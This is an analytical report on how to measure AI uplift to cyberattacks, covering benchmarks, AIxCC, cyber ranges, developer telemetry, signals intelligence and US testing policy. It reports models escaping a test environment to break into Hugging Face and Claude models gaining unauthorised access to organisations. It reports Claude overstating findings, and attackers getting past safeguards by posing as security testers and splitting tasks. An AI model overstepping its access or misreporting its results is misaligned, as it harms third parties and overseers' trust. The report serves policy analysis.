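Lee and colleagues also told two models to rely only on their own reasoning, without changing their tools. The success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, a relative drop of 29%. The difference was 14 successes out of 360, which could partly be luck. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using what they legitimately knew. All the models were old by 2026. A stronger model needs published answers less often, but nobody can tell from its score alone whether it used them.

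### Bug bounties

A bug bounty avoids published answers because the flaws are new, at least to the company paying for them, and that company decides whether each report is correct. Lee and colleagues note that in 2025 an AI system built by XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform. The system had therefore found many flaws in real products and had its reports accepted by the products' owners, which no CTF score could establish.

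HackerOne ranks people by reputation points, which they earn for valid reports and can lose for bad ones. The ranking rewards volume, so a system that reports 200 modest flaws can beat a person who finds three very serious ones. It also leaves out everyone who sells to an exploit broker or works for an intelligence agency. The rank doesn't show how many products the system searched without success, or what the search cost. Because the failures are missing, outsiders can't calculate a success rate from a leaderboard, just as they can't from a report on a state's successful intrusions.

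Companies also choose which results to seek. Petrov and Volkov invited nine AI hacking startups to their first contest. None accepted, though one they had not invited entered. They suspected that some startups preferred to build their reputations in other ways, such as through bounty rankings.

BountyBench turns past bounties into controlled tasks, so it records failures as well as successes. It contains 40 flaws for which companies had paid between $10 and $30,485. According to Shapira, the best systems found five of the flaws unaided, exploited 27 when told what the flaw was and patched 36. Each system had up to three attempts, and all of them predate Mythos Preview, so a current model would probably do better. The differences between the tasks are still useful, because a leaderboard position mostly reflects skill at finding flaws, while an attacker with a list of N-days mostly needs to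 exploit known ones.

Bounties have become less reliable as a measure because AI produces so many bad reports. Curl suspended its paid bounty in January 2026, citing a surge in poor AI-written reports. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) quotes press coverage of that decision and adds that reports to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March and that most proved false.

Suppose a bug bounty programme receives 100 reports a week, of which 20 are real, and its staff can check all of them. Later it receives 400 a week, of which 40 are real, but the staff can still check only 100. If they choose at random, they will confirm about ten. The number of confirmed flaws has halved even though hackers are finding twice as many.

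### The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025 and tested whether software could find and fix flaws with no human help. The organisers planted flaws in the target software, so they knew how many of these each team had missed. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit with AI companies, and its system had to run unattended for about 143 hours.

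Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the competition's design using its database and the teams' code. The organisers planted 63 flaws across 24 widely used open-source programs, such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that no AI model could have memorised them. In some tasks a system had to search a whole program, and in others only a recent change to it.

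A system earned points for four things:

- **Proof of a flaw:** 1 to 2 points for an input that makes the program crash or misbehave.
- **Patch:** 3 to 6 points for a fix that leaves the program working.
- **Assessment:** 0.5 to 1 point for judging correctly whether someone else's report of a flaw was valid.
- **Bundle:** up to 7 points for linking the proof, patch and report of the same flaw, and a loss of up to 7 for linking them wrongly.

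Early answers to the first three earned twice as much as last-minute ones. The organisers then reduced the score for each task if many submissions were wrong. The published examples of the reduction fit this formula, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate:

**multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4**

The penalty for wrong submissions was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. This punished guessing only lightly, but Theori's system, which got 44% of its submissions right, lost 16.3 points, enough to give second place to Trail of Bits, a security company. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech and others, won with 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219.

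### The AIxCC results and their two sets of percentages

Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The software's maintainers had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which the systems had patched 12.

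Two sets of percentages circulate because the organisers first announced 70 planted flaws but later found that there had been only 63. Carney used the figure of 70 on stage in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, and a DARPA podcast also used it. DARPA later corrected its announcement.

| Planted flaws | Number | Share of 70 | Share of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 | 77% | 86% |
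| Patched | 43 | 61% | 68% |

The corrected announcement still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems found, but it is a share of all the flaws planted. As a share of those found, the figure would be 80%.

The best-known figure from the contest, about $152 per task, is even easier to misread. ACTION AI Institute, whose director advised one of the finalists, presents it as the average cost to identify and patch a vulnerability. But Carney defined it as the cost of one successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so if the organisers divided that by the number of successes, they counted about 2,360 of them. Many must have concerned the same flaws, because DARPA counted 72 different ones. Dividing the total by 72 gives about $5,000 per flaw, including the cost of patching. Even that overstates what one team would pay, because seven teams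 were repeating each other's work.

The final also rewarded things other than skill at finding flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They had made the job easier by pointing it at the right parts of the code, and the organisers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find in order to test patching. Still, the systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not, mostly because language models could work out what kind of input a program expected. In 15 of those 22 cases, the task identified which code had recently changed, a hint that an attacker searching for an old flaw would not have.

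Reliability strongly affected the results. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped working partway through the final, and the researchers concluded that a system that reliably applied basic methods would have placed in the top three. An assessor who treated the scores as a ranking of hacking skill would therefore underrate some of the losing teams.

Patching flaws is harder to score than finding them. The researchers also had Claude Code write patches, and human reviewers rejected 20 out of 53 that had passed every automatic check. Some stopped the crash but left the underlying flaw. The bigger limitation for judging attackers is that a proof in AIxCC only had to trigger a flaw. Nobody had to write an exploit that took control of a machine, let alone use it on a network.

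### What happened to the AIxCC systems

All seven teams published their systems, which could have given attackers an automated way to find flaws. However, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than six months later the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and a cloud setup that the organisers had shut down. Some teams had, however, released versions or instructions for running their systems elsewhere.

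Chin and colleagues, some of whom work at the same university as the winners, Team Atlanta, rebuilt the team's system to run on ordinary machines. It found ten new flaws in eight open-source projects, three of them serious. Another finalist, Shellphish, is turning its system into a commercial product. A well-organised criminal group could presumably have rebuilt Team Atlanta's system too, but general-purpose models soon made doing so less worthwhile.

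### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests what an attacker can do after breaking in. UK AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with access to one of them. The table gives results from The Decoder and from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August.

| Model | Average steps completed | Whole attack completed |
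|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was only modestly better on cyber tests. Small differences mean little with ten attempts per model, because six successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%.

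Kimi K3 matters because Moonshot, the Chinese company that made it, planned to let anyone download it. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint tests. The two institutes also gave it ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws. It still did better than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software, so its low score on this test does not make it harmless.

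A long attack also exaggerates differences between models. If every step had the same chance of success, a model with a 98.4% chance per step would complete all 32 steps in six attempts out of ten, while one with a 93.1% chance would do so in one out of ten. These figures are only illustrative because some steps are harder than others, but they show how a modest improvement could make Kimi K3's successor far more dangerous.

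The same arithmetic shows how much it matters that the range has no defenders. If a defender had a 5% chance of catching and removing the intruder at each step, the intruder would get through all 32 steps only 19% of the time. A model that completes the undefended attack in 60% of attempts would then succeed in about 12%. With a 1% chance of detection per step, it would succeed in 43%. The result depends more on the quality of the defenders than on the difference between the best models.

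Some real networks are no better defended than the range. In July 2026, during another test of exploit writing, OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Aspen Digital reports that the models were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. These cases show that models can break into real organisations, but a few accidents aren't enough to estimate how often they would succeed.

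### Repairs with and without tradecraft

The table lists the main faults of open tests, with repairs that anyone could make and repairs that would draw on agency holdings.

| Fault | What an open designer can do | What an agency could add |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation: models solve every task | Write longer tasks, and record cost as well as success | Problems that took its own staff months |
| Models have seen the answers | Write new tasks or use live contests | Tasks that it never publishes |
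| Planted flaws are unlike real ones | Use real flaws disclosed after the model's training | Flaws that are still secret |
| Nobody defends the network | Install commercial monitoring and hire defenders | Records of how real targets reacted |
| Stealth is unnecessary | End the attempt when the defenders notice | Operators' judgement of what would go unnoticed |

Test designers working in the open are already making some of these fixes. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) recommends refreshing tasks regularly and using networks in which the model has to find its own targets, combine exploits and get past active defences. UK AISI is adding active defences to its ranges. David Slater of the security firm Armadin told Axios that tests should also measure the effort and cost of longer attacks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026).

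An agency's secrets would help least in fixing tests that are saturated or whose answers are already known, because those tests need new tasks, which outsiders can also write. Its tradecraft would help more in testing defence and stealth. A security company can judge whether its own product noticed an intruder, but an agency's operators know which alarms real defenders ignored and which ones ended an operation. But that knowledge matters mainly for well-defended targets. Criminals mostly attack organisations that use commercial security products or none, and a test designer without secret knowledge can install the same products.

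Civilian tests can draw on some of this knowledge. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements with AI developers that allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across government. An agency's operators could help grade a model there without publishing how they work.

### Many eyes and training targets

The best argument for open tests is that outsiders find their mistakes. Meta once reported that models succeeded at one kind of memory attack 5% of the time. Google's Project Zero gave a model better tools and reached 100%, as Petrov and Volkov recount. On another test, other researchers using the same model raised a reported 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. Lee and colleagues found 26 tasks with faults such as missing files in the set they examined. A secret test with errors like these could seriously underrate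 a model, and nobody outside the agency could object.

Outsiders introduce errors too. The survey of AI penetration testing wrongly states that Lee and colleagues got their 29% drop by removing 71 cases of memorisation. The 71 cases were web searches by one agent, and the drop came from a separate experiment with a different instruction. But because the original paper is public, anyone can check it and correct the mistake.

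The reply is that developers soon train on any published test. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that developers optimise for a fixed, open test until scores bunch at the top and stop being informative. Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. Both companies sell AI security tools and gain from declaring the old tests obsolete, but the Cybench results support their argument.

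Keeping tasks secret until the test begins is enough to answer most of this objection. AIxCC used new flaws, and its organisers later gave the tasks and data to Zhang, Park and colleagues, who showed that a fuzzer could find half of the flaws. Some of those researchers had competed in the final, but DARPA also promised to publish the material so that others could check it. Live CTF contests work similarly. However, each set of tasks gives only one clean result, so scores from different years are hard to compare.

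A tester can get round this by running the same old model on every new set of tasks. If its score falls from 40% to 20%, the new tasks are probably harder. This only works if the model stays available, and Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of one experiment because Anthropic had withdrawn it. An open-weight model would be a better choice, since anyone with a copy can keep running it.

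## Developers' records and signals intelligence on real AI-assisted attacks

Tests measure what a model can do against targets the tester chose. How much attackers gain from AI depends on how they use it, and their victims see only part of that use. AI developers can see more through telemetry, their records of how people use their models, and intelligence agencies can see more through signals intelligence.

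### What each source records

When people use a model on its developer's own service, the developer can keep their prompts, the model's replies and its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software, such as a network scanner). These records include failed attempts and targets the attacker gave up on, which security companies rarely learn about. Automated filters flag suspicious accounts for investigators to examine.

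But developers can seldom tell from an account who is behind it, because attackers lie about their names and hide their locations. They may need outside help to identify an attacker. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes an early case in which Microsoft told OpenAI what it had seen on servers used by known hacking groups, so that OpenAI could look for misuse of its models.

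Signals intelligence can begin before an attack. An agency inside a hacking group's network may be able to read its orders, target lists and reports to superiors. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that their country's spies had entered the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in 2014. The spies watched the group attack the US State Department. They also used a security camera in the corridor to see who worked for the group, which a developer's logs could hardly show as well.

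The public may not hear about such monitoring for years, as happened with China's Unit 61398, or may never hear about it. An agency may even hesitate to warn victims, because attackers who find their targets prepared will look for the leak.

| | Developer's telemetry | Signals intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Prompts, replies, tool calls and accounts on one company's service | Orders, tools, messages and results, wherever the agency has access |
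| Attributes an attack to | Accounts, and a group if other evidence links them | Sometimes a particular unit or person |
| Available | Once a filter or an investigator notices the account | Possibly before the attack, possibly years later |
| Who sees it | The developer's staff and anyone they tell | Officials with clearance, and some allies |

Foreign spies might also see developers' logs. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated state hackers. Anthropic replied that the RAND reviewers had no access to its systems. If state hackers got into a developer's logs, they could learn which of their accounts the developer had noticed.

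### The Claude campaign of September 2025

The most detailed public account based on telemetry is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and described as Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. It spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, and published its report in November.

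The group had built a system that connected copies of Claude Code to ordinary, mostly open-source hacking tools. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. Their system also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

A human operator chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote an exploit and reported what it had found. If the operator approved, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other machines and searched databases for anything of intelligence value. The operator also approved what to steal. Claude kept written notes throughout. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

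Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and the person spent five to 20 minutes. People therefore supplied about 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples. Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10% to 20%, but doesn't say how it measured this or whether it counted the time spent building the system.

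Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often overstated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

If the "handful" was five, the group succeeded against about 17% of its targets. That would be an estimate of p′, the success rate with AI, but it can't be compared with p because Anthropic's records don't show how well the group did before it used Claude. The records are better evidence about the number of attempts. Claude worked on several targets at once and made thousands of requests, at times several per second, which no human team could match.

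Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because by Anthropic's account the group behind it was well resourced and had built its own system.

### What outsiders could check

Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are the network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let people search their own records for the same intruders. It also named no victims and gave no evidence for the link to the Chinese state. Anthropic had a commercial interest too, since the report recommends AI, and Claude in particular, for defence. The report does say that Anthropic notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations, so some of them could presumably check parts of the story, but the public could not.

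Trend Micro had access to leaked conversations in which a group used an AI agent to break into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Another published report on the breaches included indicators, which Trend Micro used to confirm that both reports described the same group.

But indicators would have settled only part of the argument about Claude. A network address can help a victim confirm that the intruders were there, but it can't show that a model did 80% or 90% of the work. An independent reader would need the logs to check that. The critics' case is therefore strongest on attribution, where Anthropic could have published more without sharing its logs.

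Another company can't match an Anthropic group label like GTG-16003 to a group it already tracks unless somebody shares a trace that both companies have seen. This problem has grown with the number of cases. Malpedia links 37 of these labels to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

### AI in attacks during 2026

In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login check after a password, in a popular open-source administration tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their errors probably hindered them. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker released a patch.

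Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on records from Gemini, Google's own model, and on investigations of break-ins and other research. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini and that nobody identified the model they did use, so the sources other than Gemini's records were essential in this case. Without logs from the developer of the model used, outsiders can't tell how many attempts the exploit took or how much of the work the criminals did themselves.

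In August the Israeli security company Dream described an attack by AI agents on a government in Asia. Over four days in July, the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that the agents moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

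Dream would not name the victim, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that messages tied to the hacking tool were in Simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. The use of Simplified Chinese is a reasonable clue to the operators' background but weak evidence of who employed them. Neither Dream nor Taiwan gave the attack's origin more precisely than "overseas".

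Dream and the ministry also described the attack differently. Press coverage of Dream's findings called it the first known fully autonomous attack on a government, while the ministry said the hackers had combined conventional methods with AI agents. Dream gains customers if the attack sounds unprecedented. The ministry had reason to play it down, and stressed that the affected bodies had "handled" the incident (AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026)). Both agree that AI agents did much of the work.

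By autumn attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. Over the summer a Chinese engineer had released Artex, a free tool that directs AI agents through an intrusion. It was meant for defenders, but criminals and state hackers soon adopted it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, some intruders using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also said that people with minimal expertise could use it to attack several complex targets at once. This evidence supports Anthropic's warning about less experienced groups much better than the Claude campaign did.

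The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, said on 30 November that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving tools of this kind. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that the agency would not say how many federal agencies had been hit. CISA thought the tools let attackers work faster and against more targets but did not change their methods. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, saying that attackers were using its models to speed up old methods and had not gained new offensive abilities from them.

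The clearest effect in the uplift formula is on a′, the number of attempts. The effect on p′ is less certain and may be negative against a well-defended network. Joe Lin, who runs the offensive cyber company Twenty, said that attackers who move this fast give up stealth and depth. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Lin and reports that American officials had become more confident that hackers tied to China were behind a series of breaches at US agencies. One breach was of an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information, and any signals intelligence those agencies had at the time did not prevent it.

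The officials who blamed China spoke to the New York Times but did not publish their evidence, so readers have the same difficulty checking their claim as they had with Anthropic's attribution a year earlier. Outsiders can check more of the FBI's work. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the bureau's December notice lists 102 network addresses and traces that the tool leaves behind.

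### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, both the developer and the victim could investigate openly, which is unusual. OpenAI had set up the test and knew the models were its own, and Hugging Face could examine its own systems. In an ordinary attack, the developer usually can't see what happened on the victim's network, and the victim can't see what the attacker asked the model to do.

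The models broke in without a person directing them, but that is weak evidence of how much they would help a criminal. A criminal would have to get past the safeguards on a public service and would want something more useful than access to whichever site a model happened to reach.

Crellin reports that Anthropic discovered the three break-ins by its own models when OpenAI's incident prompted it to look. A developer can therefore have a record of a break-in it doesn't know about, even when its own staff are running the model.

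### What both sources miss

The biggest gap in American developers' telemetry is that it doesn't cover attacks using other developers' models. Artex has no model of its own and works with almost any. When the FBI examined Artex systems that attackers controlled, it found that they mostly used Chinese models, especially the cheap Flash versions of DeepSeek, which rarely refused requests presented as security testing. DeepSeek may have records of attackers who use its own service, but if attackers download an open-weight model and run it privately, no one else has records of how they use it.

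Attackers can also divide their work between services. In June the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong belonging to a campaign against governments and financial firms in several countries. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek to rework exploits, plan ways round defences and write deceptive web pages. Each developer would have seen only the requests sent to its own model, and some of those may have looked harmless without the others.

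Even on a developer's own service, an attacker may be using someone else's account. Google Cloud reports that attackers seek anonymous access to the best models through specialised middleware that passes on their requests. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI, then using those keys to search for more. The developer's telemetry would lead an investigator to the company whose key was stolen.

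Some attackers use AI in ways that look like ordinary programming. The security company Bitdefender found that suspected Chinese hackers had used AI while writing malware to spy on Central Asian governments. Greig (2026), in *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*, reports that the operation had run for nearly a year before months of work on infected machines uncovered it. The AI's developer might have seen only requests for help with code.

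Signals intelligence fills some of these gaps, since an agency inside a group's network can see an open-weight model running there. But agencies can't watch everyone, and they will usually put a foreign military unit ahead of a new ransomware gang. An agency may therefore know a great deal about a few state teams and almost nothing about the thousands of people who have just downloaded Artex. It may also read a group's orders and results without seeing the commands the group's model ran. Secrecy limits who can use or question what the agency finds.

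Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. That is plausible for attackers who run their own models, but AI agents also leave more evidence. They write down what they tried and what they found, as Claude did in 2025, and careless operators leave those notes on servers that others can reach. Hunt.io, a private company, obtained operators' logs, exploits and source code stolen from victims from 13 servers, without intercepting anyone's communications. Collecting such material once took an intelligence agency. Careful state teams will leave it exposed less often, so this kind of evidence helps least with the top tier of attackers.

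### One invented case

Suppose a developer bans a set of accounts that used its model to attack 40 organisations in a month. According to the model's notes, it got into 11 of the organisations. The developer suspects a foreign state but can't prove it, and doesn't know how the group performed before it had AI.

An intelligence agency has copied a foreign military unit's monthly report. The unit attacked 60 organisations and got into nine. In the same month a year earlier, the same staff attacked 12 without AI and got into three. The report includes a list of targets and a mention of the open-weight model the unit now runs on its own server, but no description of how the staff carried out each attack.

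If the two organisations can lawfully compare their lists, they find that all 40 of the developer's targets are among the unit's 60. Six of the nine confirmed break-ins are also among the 40, so the model was wrong about the other five break-ins it reported.

| Attacks | Targets | Break-ins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year earlier, without AI | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| This year, with the developer's model | 40 | 6 | 15% |
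| This year, other attacks | 20 | 3 | 15% |

The unit made five times as many attempts as before, so it achieved six more break-ins a month even though its success rate fell from 25% to 15%. Working alone, the developer would have put the success rate at 28% and had no baseline to compare it with, while the agency could have counted the extra break-ins but not identified their cause. The logs show that the developer's model did most of the work on the 40 targets.

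The comparison also bears on whether the ban will do any good. If the unit used its own open-weight model for the other 20 attacks, that model did as well as the developer's, and the unit may switch to it. But three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 38%, and the unit may have kept the easier targets for its own model. Checking whether it did would require knowing how well the 60 victims had defended themselves, which neither the developer nor the agency has recorded.

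## Classified testing by the NSA and published testing by civilian institutes

Neither the developer nor the agency in that example could have worked out the model's effect alone. Government testers have a similar problem, because civilian institutes specialise in testing models while intelligence agencies know more about real attacks. The United States first put a civilian institute at the centre of this work, with the NSA contributing. In 2026 it gave the NSA the deciding role and told the civilian institute to stop publishing its findings.

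### The arrangement before June 2026

In an October 2024 national security memorandum, the White House (2024) gave the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to develop a way of running fast, classified tests of AI models. The tests had to assess how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations if misused, which is a question about uplift as well as the model's skill. The agency has since renamed the center, and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes its purpose as helping national security systems and defence companies adopt AI securely.

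The memorandum also gave the AI Safety Institute, the civilian body that became CAISI, 180 days to test at least two leading models before their release, if developers cooperated. These tests also covered hacking, along with chemical and biological weapons. Other agencies had to send the institute their test results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If a model looked dangerous, the institute would be the government's main contact with its developer.

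A month later the institute set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories among its first members. The members planned to develop tests and run exercises together.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to its parent institute, NIST, which gave the figure when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Some of the evaluations were of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so the results suggest what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model, and most attackers would do worse.

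CAISI's leadership was unsettled. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center's new director, Chris Fall, replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create the classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The table is based on the order's text in the Federal Register.

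| Step | Who is responsible | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified benchmark | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting White House officials and NIST | No |
| Designate a covered frontier model | The NSA director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and defence officials | No |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer | Yes |
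| Choose trusted partners for early access | The government and the developer together | Yes |

NIST has input into how the agencies build the benchmark, but the NSA director is not required to consult it before designating a model. NIST's CAISI therefore has no guaranteed part in the decision, despite its 40 evaluations.

The order does not make fully clear how much the NSA director decides. The three agencies "determine the threshold" for a covered frontier model, and the director then makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not clearly specify who decides what is appropriate. A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning which tasks the model passed.

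The 30 days also start earlier than some press accounts suggest, before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If those partners then have the model for two months, the government will have had it for up to three months before general release. The order allows limits on how officials use the model during that time but does not specify them.

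Section 3 ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Christopher Koopman, who had objected that developers could not contest the benchmark, said that a company can refuse access but not the designation, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. He is right about released models, since the NSA can test those like any other customer. But the agency normally cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, so refusing access would in practice usually prevent the designation too.

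### What CAISI stopped publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account. According to that account, some others in the administration thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government.

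The pause lasted well beyond the 60 days. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press article from 8 November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. By then the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after the president's preferred term for AI.

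Publishing has resumed only in part. In October, Scale AI released a test of the risks from AI in chemistry, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as the first from its partnership with the centre. On 24 November the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. Both publications provide methods rather than findings about particular models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, updated in August, did contain findings, but it assessed a Chinese model and included American ones only for comparison. Outsiders therefore still cannot read what the centre has found when measuring uplift from the leading American models.

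### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Withholding the framework is harder to defend than keeping the benchmark secret, because a procedure for submitting models need not contain test items or tradecraft.

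The participants are also largely unknown. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies had joined.

Access to all models would have to include open-weight ones, which the order does not mention and the framework leaves out. The NSA can download these models, so it hardly needs permission to test them. But a 30-day head start is useful only if the developer agrees to wait before releasing the model, and a Chinese company has little reason to give an American spy agency early access. Once the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The framework therefore gives defenders no warning about the models that intruders using Artex mostly chose. The NSA could still help by testing such models quickly and telling defenders what it found.

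### Models held back

The government has restricted models despite the bar on licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to comply, but said the government's security concern did not justify the measure. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that more than 100 security experts asked the government to reverse the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

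The disagreement is about the baseline. If the experts were right, withdrawing the two models reduced uplift very little and took a useful tool from defenders. A published comparison of several models on the same tasks would have settled much of the argument. CAISI was the obvious body to produce one, but officials had just told it to stop publishing.

The NSA also had access problems that month. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links these to a separate dispute, in which the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". An agency that depends on voluntary access can lose it for reasons unrelated to testing, which is reason enough for an assessor to want several agencies to have access.

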